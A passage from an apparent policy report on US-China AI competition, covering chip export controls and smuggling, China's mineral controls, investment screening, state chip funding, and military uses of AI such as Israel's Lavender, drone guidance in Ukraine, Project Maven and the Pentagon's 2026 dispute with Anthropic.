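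Stockpiles have delayed the effect of the controls. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Huawei had also stockpiled processors made by TSMC. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without them. Epoch AI expects that even if China's memory industry grows very fast, Huawei will make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, fewer than Nvidia is making in 2026.

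Huawei is strongest at connecting its chips. It plans to ship systems that join up to 8,192 of them, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, though distant chips in such a system communicate more slowly. Huawei can also use more electricity for the same amount of compute. Its data centre at Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. OpenAI uses about 1.1 kilowatts, calculated from figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

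Software is another handicap. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The delivery company Meituan has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If that is true, Chinese chips can now train large models, though China still makes too few of them.

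The controls may have helped Huawei improve the software for its chips. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies keep finding faults in it, and the controls have shifted some of that work to Huawei's chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

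### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there. Prosecutors and journalists have described cases that add up to nearly 300,000. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It assumed that about a quarter of the chips leaving legal supply chains had come to light, which gave 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about unobserved trade, and the final range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

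SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, gives a higher figure. Its *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 12 November 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting those Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 equalled about 1.7 million H100s, so 1.5 gigawatts would be roughly 1.3 million. That is within Epoch AI's range, though SemiAnalysis's count extends most of a year later.

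SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its estimate, so outsiders cannot fully check it, but some of the evidence is public. Taiwan's customs service records where a server is going, while China's records where it was made. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, found that China reports 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan reports in server exports to China, so most of this trade passes through other countries. Ordinary servers are also shipped this way legally, but the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that they contain AI chips. SemiAnalysis values this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

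Some buyers need very few chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. A frontier laboratory needs tens of thousands of chips, so the controls can hold it back even if some chips get through, but they cannot keep small numbers away from military researchers.

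Prosecutors have begun to pursue the larger cases. In March 2026 the United States charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, in a case involving $2.5 billion of servers. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 alone. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the servers went to a Bangkok company called OBON. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. In Singapore, the head of Aperia, an early Nvidia partner, is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty.

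Renting chips was legal until November 2026 and may have mattered as much as smuggling. King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's compute by more than 60%. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's total. The November rule restricts rentals abroad, but Singer and colleagues expected that restricting only those would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead.

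All this weakens the claim that Chinese models prove compute is unimportant. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the controls began. Only four other Chinese companies had as many, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. According to financing filings cited by Grunewald, Moonshot, which made the best open-weight model of late 2026, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings. Chinese developers have been efficient, but outsiders don't know how much compute they used.

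### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. CFR's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Megaspeed came under a newly formed Singapore owner three weeks after the October 2023 controls on companies with Chinese headquarters. Four days later it became an official Nvidia cloud partner, though it had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion.

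When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the American government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them in other warehouses, but gave no number. Megaspeed denies smuggling. On 16 or 17 November 2026, American officials confirmed a criminal investigation led by the Justice Department, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). They also said that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. CFR reports that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

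The controls have limited China's access to advanced chips, but they have not stopped Chinese companies from building competitive models. "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report", published in December 2024, says the model was trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 export rules. The United States restricted sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main constraint was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. This suggests that the controls have hindered Chinese developers, though it does not show how far ahead they would be without them.

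On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips", according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had never acknowledged the smuggling before. He also told the senators that Nvidia had broken no rules and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

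Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens, but he did not say how many chips have been diverted. Chris McGuire, who wrote CFR's analysis, considers that number the most important question.

### Why China ordered few H200s

It seems odd that Chinese companies bought so few Nvidia chips legally if they will pay smugglers for them. According to the Institute for Progress in Washington, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s by early March 2026, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for import approvals from Beijing. In April Lutnick said that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had arrived in China by November.

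| Source of China's chips | Equivalent in H100s | Period | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production | 880,000 | 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Smuggling | 660,000 | To the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Legal H20 imports | 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Licensed H200 imports | 40,000 | December 2025 to November 2026 | Grunewald |

The main reason is that Beijing discouraged the purchases. According to AI Central, a commentator's newsletter, Chinese customs officers were told to block H200s the same month Washington cleared them for sale. Beijing also told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their operations abroad, but the American licences required the chips to stay in China, so a company could hardly obey both governments.

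Beijing had treated the H20 the same way in 2025. It wants guaranteed customers for Huawei, and Washington's reversals over the H20 gave it good reason not to rely on American supply. Buyers also had better options, since smugglers offered the faster Blackwell chips and, until November, companies could rent them in Malaysia without American inspections or a 25% tariff.

The episode supports an argument IFP had made against selling such chips, that Beijing would create demand for Huawei whatever Washington allowed, so American sales would do little to hold Huawei back. But it also weakens warnings about how much the sales would help China. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, but China took about 40,000.

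### China's controls on minerals

China has its own export controls on metals that American industry needs. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Several of them go into the strong magnets in electric motors, drones and missiles. China also produces nearly all new gallium, which is used in radars and power electronics, and most germanium, which is used in infrared lenses and optical fibre. Other countries have the ores, but they let China take over the refining because it was cheap and dirty work. New refineries take years to build.

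A Chinese exporter of these metals must apply to the Ministry of Commerce for a licence, naming the buyer and the metal's intended use. The ministry has 45 working days to decide. It can approve, refuse or ask for more documents, so Beijing can restrict supplies to a particular country or company without announcing a ban. It also learns a lot about foreign supply chains from the applications.

China began to require licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, China banned sales of both metals to American buyers. In April 2025 it responded to Trump's new tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. In May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because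 it was short of parts.

The shortage gave Beijing something to bargain with. In May 2025 each country cut its tariffs on the other by 115 percentage points, but China was still slow to issue magnet licences, and Washington retaliated by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted that restriction in July, after a deal on rare earths in London. That month it also agreed to allow H20 sales again, which Lutnick said was part of the deal over magnets. Nvidia had lobbied hard for those sales, so the magnets were probably not the only reason.

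A bigger round of restrictions began on 29 September 2025, when BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Ten days later China announced rules much like America's. Foreign goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, and China would review sales for advanced chipmaking case by case. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. On 30 October he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed a truce. The United States suspended the ownership rule for a year and halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. China suspended its October rules for a year, along with the ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States, but kept the licence requirements it had introduced in April.

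China therefore won back one chip, some software and a year's relief for the subsidiaries of listed companies. It did not get EUV machines, Blackwell chips or foreign memory, and the truce did not stop Washington from restricting rented chips in November 2026. China's leverage may also shrink. Mineral controls encourage other countries to build refineries, much as chip controls encourage China to build chip factories, and a refinery is much easier to copy than an EUV machine. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, the main American rare earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

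### What would have happened without the controls

Nvidia's past sales give a rough estimate of how much compute the controls have denied China. Before the October 2023 rules, Nvidia made 20% to 25% of its data-centre sales in China and the other places those rules covered. If China alone had kept a 20% share, it would receive the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s from Nvidia in 2026, about five times Huawei's output. The real loss is probably smaller. American companies have increased their spending so fast that China's share would have fallen anyway, Beijing might have limited purchases to protect Huawei, and smuggled and rented chips have replaced some of what China lost.

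The effect on models is harder to estimate. Without the controls, Chinese companies might have used the extra chips mostly to serve more customers, and their best models would be little better than they are now. Scarcity also pushed DeepSeek to find more efficient training methods, which it published and its American rivals could copy. And because Chinese companies could still get the H800 and the H20 and rent chips, the record so far mostly shows the effect of partial controls.

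The coming year offers a better test. Huawei's stock of foreign memory should be running out, and the November rental rule will start to affect existing data centres abroad in February. If Chinese companies lose much of their compute and then fall further behind on private tests, the controls will have affected their models. If they keep up with clearly less compute, the case for the controls will be much weaker. Neither result would mean much unless somebody also counted the chips, because smuggling might replace the compute that the rental rule takes away. McGuire wants investigators to trace sales by Nvidia and its customers to establish how many chips went to each data centre.

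American models may also pull ahead for other reasons, such as the use of AI in research. Comparing Chinese companies with each other can avoid this problem. ByteDance can use large data centres abroad, while Zhipu, on the Entity List since January 2025, has fewer ways to get American technology. If compute is decisive, Zhipu should have fallen behind its Chinese rivals. Yet in October 2026 it had the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber benchmarks, which counts against the controls having a large effect, unless Zhipu has uncounted chips.

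## Investment limits and state funding

The United States also limits American investment in Chinese AI companies, through outbound investment screening. These limits have probably held China back much less than the limits on chips, because Chinese companies could raise money elsewhere. The United States, the United Kingdom and China all screen inbound investment, so that a rival cannot buy a company to get its technology. Governments also put public money into chip factories and data centres.

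### American money in Chinese AI

In August 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14105, which told the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The US Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the rule that carried out the order, describes American investments as "often more valuable than their capital alone". American investment can help these companies even though China has plenty of savings of its own, because a well-known fund also brings management advice, contacts and a reputation that attracts other investors.

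The rule took effect on 2 January 2025. It bans some deals and requires investors to report others within 30 days of completing them. For AI, the treatment depends on what the Chinese company's models are for and how much computation went into training them. The law firm Pillsbury sets out the tests:

| | Banned | Must be reported |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the model | Intended or exclusively designed for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Other models designed for those uses, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots |
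| Operations used in training | More than 10^25, or more than 10^24 if the data is mainly biological sequences | More than 10^23 |

DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, which falls between the two general limits. An American fund could therefore have bought part of DeepSeek in January 2025 and told the Treasury afterwards, unless it had reason to know of a banned purpose. Such reports can inform future policy, but they arrive too late for officials to stop the deal. The rule also exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares, so Americans can still buy stock in Alibaba.

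The US Treasury Department expected 318 reports a year on outbound investments, but its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) discloses that it received about 100 in the first 21 months, less than a fifth of what that forecast implied. The rule may have deterred investors, they may have been leaving already, or some may not be reporting. At least one company failed to report, and ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) describes the $200,000 fine it received in July 2026 over a $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company.

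Biden's order relied on a declared national emergency, which a president has to renew every year and can end at any time. Congress gave the programme a firmer basis in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which expires after seven years unless Congress renews it. The act adds hypersonic weapons and supercomputing to the list of technologies. It also extends the programme to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and, while Nicolás Maduro's government lasts, Venezuela, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* notes that the act creates a process for finding deals that investors have not reported.

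The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue the new rules, and the old ones apply until then. Its proposal of 22 October 2026 is much stricter on AI and would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the broader ban to AI progressing too fast for one compute threshold to identify the advanced models. R1, for example, was one of the best models in the world but fell below the threshold for a ban.

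A blanket ban is easier to apply, but it would restrict investment in a delivery-robot maker as tightly as investment in a frontier laboratory. It would also leave European funds free to make investments that Americans could not, and Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its partners to adopt similar rules. China's commerce ministry called the proposal discriminatory and warned of countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China urges US to halt proposed expansion of outbound investment curbs* (2026). The public can comment on the proposal until 7 December.

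### Screening foreign buyers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, screens inbound investment. It can examine any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. A 2018 law also lets it examine smaller stakes in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat or access to inside technical information. A review takes up to 45 days, and a full investigation usually takes another 45. CFIUS often approves a deal on conditions, such as denying the foreign owner access to certain data. If conditions aren't enough, it can refer the deal to the president, who alone can prohibit it. In 2017 Trump stopped a fund with Chinese state backing from buying Lattice Semiconductor, an American chip designer.

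Chinese buyers now seldom try to acquire companies like Lattice. The Asia Global Institute, at the University of Hong Kong, finds that Chinese direct investment in the United States has shrunk and moved toward industrial sectors. Meanwhile, in February 2026, the US Treasury asked for comments on a faster process for investors Washington trusts, according to PolicyRisk's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026).

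The United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act took effect in January 2022. Anyone who wants more than 25% of a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, has to notify the government first, and a deal that goes ahead without approval is void. The act applies to buyers of every nationality, including British ones, and also covers intellectual property. Ministers first used it to block a deal in July 2022, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. Google had already bought DeepMind, Britain's most important AI company, in 2014, before the act could apply.

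### How China undid Meta's purchase of Manus

China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), runs the country's security reviews of foreign investment. Its best-known AI case concerns Manus, an agent that browses the web and writes reports.

Manus came from Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In spring 2025 the Californian venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. The US Treasury looked into the deal, but Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury struggled to justify a review after Butterfly Effect moved to Singapore. The company closed its Chinese offices and laid off staff there. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes this as a way around the American restrictions.

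On 29 December 2025 Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion. Beijing now had the opposite worry, that an American company was acquiring engineers and technology that China had produced. In April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

Manus was by then a Singaporean company with an American owner. The most likely reason the order still worked is that both sides had a lot to lose in China. The founders are Chinese, and advertisers based in China spent about $18 billion with Meta in 2024, several times the price of Manus.

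Undoing the deal took months. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created since the day of the sale (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). The founders were back in control by the start of September, though China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that the ownership was still unsettled and that the Chinese company Tencent might become the largest shareholder.

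Meta returned the company, but its own employees kept whatever they had learned in eight months of ownership. The order probably matters more for other start-ups. Founders had treated Singapore as a place where a Chinese team could take American money and later sell to an American buyer. Beijing has now shown that it may block the sale. The Treasury's October proposal would block the investment too, because it covers any company whose management a Chinese citizen can direct, wherever the company is registered. Founders who remain Chinese citizens would have to do without American venture capital from the start.

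### The Board of Investment

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to create a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe the Board of Investment as a forum where the governments can discuss investment issues. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the boards would differ from earlier trade talks.

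The trade board started work first, and by November the two sides had agreed to identify $30 billion of goods in each direction for lower tariffs. The investment board has produced nothing comparable. When a reporter asked a Chinese commerce official about both boards in July, the official discussed only trade, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. maintain close communication on board of trade arrangements* (2026). Bessent gave the clearest account of the investment board's purpose in a speech on 10 November. He said it would take up practical matters such as market access for American companies and "greater predictability for Chinese companies", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

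Neither government has said that the board can approve a deal or exempt one from screening. The board could still help a Chinese battery maker, for example, find out whether CFIUS would object to a factory in Michigan before spending money on it. It is unlikely to do much for AI companies, because Bessent's department had proposed the ban on investing in Chinese AI less than three weeks before his speech.

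### Chip factories and public money

The main American subsidy comes from the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States. TSMC, for example, won $6.6 billion toward plants in Arizona that it then expected to cost $65 billion. Companies also get a tax credit, which Congress raised in 2025 from 25% to 35% of eligible costs. For a large factory, the credit can be worth more than the grant.

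The Trump administration prefers to own shares. In August 2025 it took about 10% of Intel, the struggling American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. The government had already awarded Intel that money in grants, so the deal gave the company little new support, but it did remove some of the grants' conditions. The government has also bought shares in suppliers, including the rare earth producer MP Materials. Taxpayers now gain if these companies do well, but the government also decides which chips Intel and its competitors may export, and its stake gives it a financial reason to favour Intel.

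China has run state chip funds since 2014. The national fund, usually called the Big Fund, has raised money three times, for a total of about 687 billion yuan ($95 billion), half of it in 2024. It buys stakes in companies such as SMIC and in makers of memory and chipmaking tools. A separate AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025. Local governments offer cheap land and power, and vouchers for computing time. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. The cuts help offset the cost of the extra power those chips use.

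These sums look small beside what the largest American companies spend on their own.

| Money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act factory grants | $39bn | From 2022 |
| Third round of China's Big Fund | $47bn | From 2024 |
| Alibaba's plan for AI and cloud computing | $53bn | Three years from 2025 |
| Capital spending planned by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | About $650bn | 2026 |

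At the pace they announced early in 2026, the four American companies would spend as much as all the CHIPS Act grants in about three weeks. The comparison is a little unfair to the governments, because most of the companies' money goes into data centres they expect to be profitable, while subsidies fund projects that private investors would otherwise build somewhere cheaper or not at all.

The state plays a much bigger part in China's AI spending. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that Chinese investment in AI infrastructure and equipment could reach $98 billion that year, including $56 billion from the government. Some of the spending has been wasted. A chip factory in Wuhan with a planned budget of 128 billion yuan collapsed in 2020 without making a chip, and in 2025 Chinese media reported that up to 80% of the country's newly built AI computing capacity was idle. Some subsidized American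 projects have also disappointed, such as Intel's Ohio factory, which is at least five years late.

State funding has also had successes, not just waste. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja et al., 2024) found that China's state venture funds picked companies that looked weaker at the time than those private funds chose, but later grew faster. Private investors also tended to follow the state funds. A government fund can therefore supply some of the reputation that the US Treasury thought made American money so valuable.

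### Whether Chinese start-ups were short of money

Americans used to be important investors in Chinese AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in 2023 that they had taken part in 401 deals between 2015 and 2021, about 17% of all investments in Chinese AI companies. Those deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37% of the money the companies raised. That total includes money from other investors in the same deals, so the Americans' own share was smaller.

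Much of this investment had stopped before the restrictions began. According to the data company PitchBook, venture investment in China by American firms fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, the year before Biden's order. These figures cover all industries. Beijing's crackdown on its internet companies had frightened investors, and it had become harder for Chinese start-ups to list their shares in New York. The prospect of American restrictions, which Congress was debating in 2021, may also have contributed. No study seems to have separated the effect of the 2025 rule from these other causes, and the small number of reported deals would make that difficult.

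The best Chinese companies have found money despite the investment limits. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, whose founder complained about chips rather than money. Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised more than $1.1 billion between them. Americans can buy those shares on the exchange, and the proposed rule would still allow this.

Money still matters. American AI companies raise far more than Chinese ones, and a Chinese company with unlimited access to Nvidia chips would soon need far more than a Hong Kong listing can raise. For now, the chip shortage restricts how much Chinese companies can usefully spend, so investment limits would have more effect if Washington relaxed the chip controls.

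The advice and contacts that come with American money are harder to replace, but some had reached China long before 2023. Sequoia Capital, one of the most successful American venture firms, had run a Chinese branch since 2005. In June 2023 it announced that the branch would become independent, and the new firm, HongShan, soon invested in Moonshot.

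## What AI is doing in war

Armed forces already use AI to find and rank targets, and to steer drones over the last stretch of an attack. In nearly all the known cases a person still approves the attack, though the approval may take only seconds. Most of the evidence is from the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. It is weaker than the evidence on chips or investment, because much of it comes from anonymous soldiers, manufacturers and governments at war.

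### Israel's target lists in Gaza

Israel has used at least two decision-support systems in the war that began in October 2023. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings to bomb, while Lavender proposes people, according to Common Dreams. The Conversation reports that a former intelligence officer called the Gospel "a mass assassination factory". Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, said the Gospel produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 fighting. Analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

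Nearly everything the public knows about Lavender comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 that relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. They said the Israeli army trained the system on data about known militants and used it to give almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of the militants' characteristics they shared, such as changing phones often. Fortune (2024) reports that the list of people with high scores grew to as many as 37,000. The training data included some civil defence workers, so the system may have learned to mistake people like them for militants.

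The officers put Lavender's accuracy at about 90%. If that held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though nobody has published how many of them the army attacked. A third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a listed person came home, often to a family. One officer quoted in Longreads (2024) described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

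The army disputes much of this. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army maintains that the software only advises and that people make the key decisions. Nover, in *Israel’s lethal AI*, notes that the army did not deny that Lavender exists, and Fortune could not verify the officers' claims.

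Both accounts could be partly true, because an army can require independent checks that its officers skip under pressure. An outside review of the approval records could settle the question, but Israel has not allowed one.

### Drones that lose their signal

Small drones do much of the killing in Ukraine. A pilot usually steers one through a video link, which both armies try to jam. The link also weakens as the drone drops behind trees or buildings, so a pilot often loses control just before the drone strikes.

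CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes a small module with a camera and a chip that soldiers can attach to an ordinary drone. The pilot flies toward the target and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks the target from one video frame to the next and corrects the drone's course, even if the signal disappears. Some modules can also navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored images.

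CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit would then need fewer than two drones for each hit, instead of five to ten. The software could recognise targets about a kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres. But the study counts a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a success, so the share of drones that destroy their targets may be lower. Outsiders also cannot easily check such figures during a war.

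The technology has since spread, but the drones still need pilots. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that in June soldiers still flew the drones by hand most of the way. In August an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment said that Ukraine was making more use of drones that can finish an attack after losing contact (24 Канал, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026). A month later *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (УНН, 2026) reported that AI still could not fully replace the operator.

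Fibre-optic cable is a cheap alternative to AI for guiding drones despite jamming. The drone trails a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands, so the enemy has no signal to jam. According to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026), these drones make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable limits range and can snag, but it lets the pilot control the drone until impact.

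War Room (2025), a US Army War College journal, describes the Russian and Ukrainian armies turning first to cables and then to AI targeting. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published an analysis of the V2U, a Russian drone that it said could search for and choose targets by itself. The drone's computer contained an Nvidia module, which shows that such a weapon needs little compute and that it is hard to keep the parts from Russia.

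If that analysis is right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon. A drone that only follows the target its pilot has marked does not count as one, because a person chose the target.

### Maven and the Iran war

Project Maven has become the main American targeting system. Google left the project in 2018, and the data company Palantir took over much of the work. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the system's two main parts. Computer vision software, trained on thousands of hours of drone footage, marks vehicles and people in new images. The Maven Smart System puts these detections on one screen with data from radar, satellites and written reports, so that officers can pick a target and pass it on for approval much faster.

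Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 people now use Maven. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Maven does seem to save time. In 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported that an American army corps using it could do with about 20 people the targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

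Maven's largest test came when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. After a month the total was 13,000. Nobody has shown how many targets they would have struck without Maven, and planners had already spent years preparing for such a war.

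A strike on the first day hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. American officials have told reporters that the United States was involved. Journalists have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its own findings, so Maven's part in the mistake remains uncertain.

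American forces deployed Maven to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where such harm increased. Maven may not have caused the increase. Trump had loosened the rules for attacks in Somalia earlier in 2017, and it is still secret which strikes used Maven.

The 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State illustrates the limits of the technology. The Maven software detected a vehicle that American analysts had missed, but it could not identify the people inside. The ground commander ordered an attack on the vehicle. Two of the three people in it died, and the third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected that account.

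### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed who decides how a military may use a language model. Anthropic let American forces use Claude, but its contract barred "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the Iran war began.

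Hegseth then declared Claude a risk to the military's supply chain. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the first penalties.

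The government's best argument is that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how to fight. Commanders can't plan around a tool that may not do what they ask. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that Anthropic and the government had disagreed over whether the contract allowed its use in an operation overseas.

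Anthropic's best argument is that the law sets few limits on autonomous weapons. No American statute bans them. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a defence secretary can rewrite it. Under the "any lawful use" wording, the only firm limit on autonomous weapons would have been a policy that Hegseth controlled.

Two courts reached different results under different laws:

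- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. Her order still let the Pentagon stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, points out.
- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. It found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's opinions.

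Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree.

Whatever the courts decide, one company's limits can do little to restrain an army that has other suppliers. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with OpenAI almost immediately. In Lin's court, the government's lawyers defended excluding Claude by arguing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. That argument applies equally to the models the Pentagon kept.

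### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom
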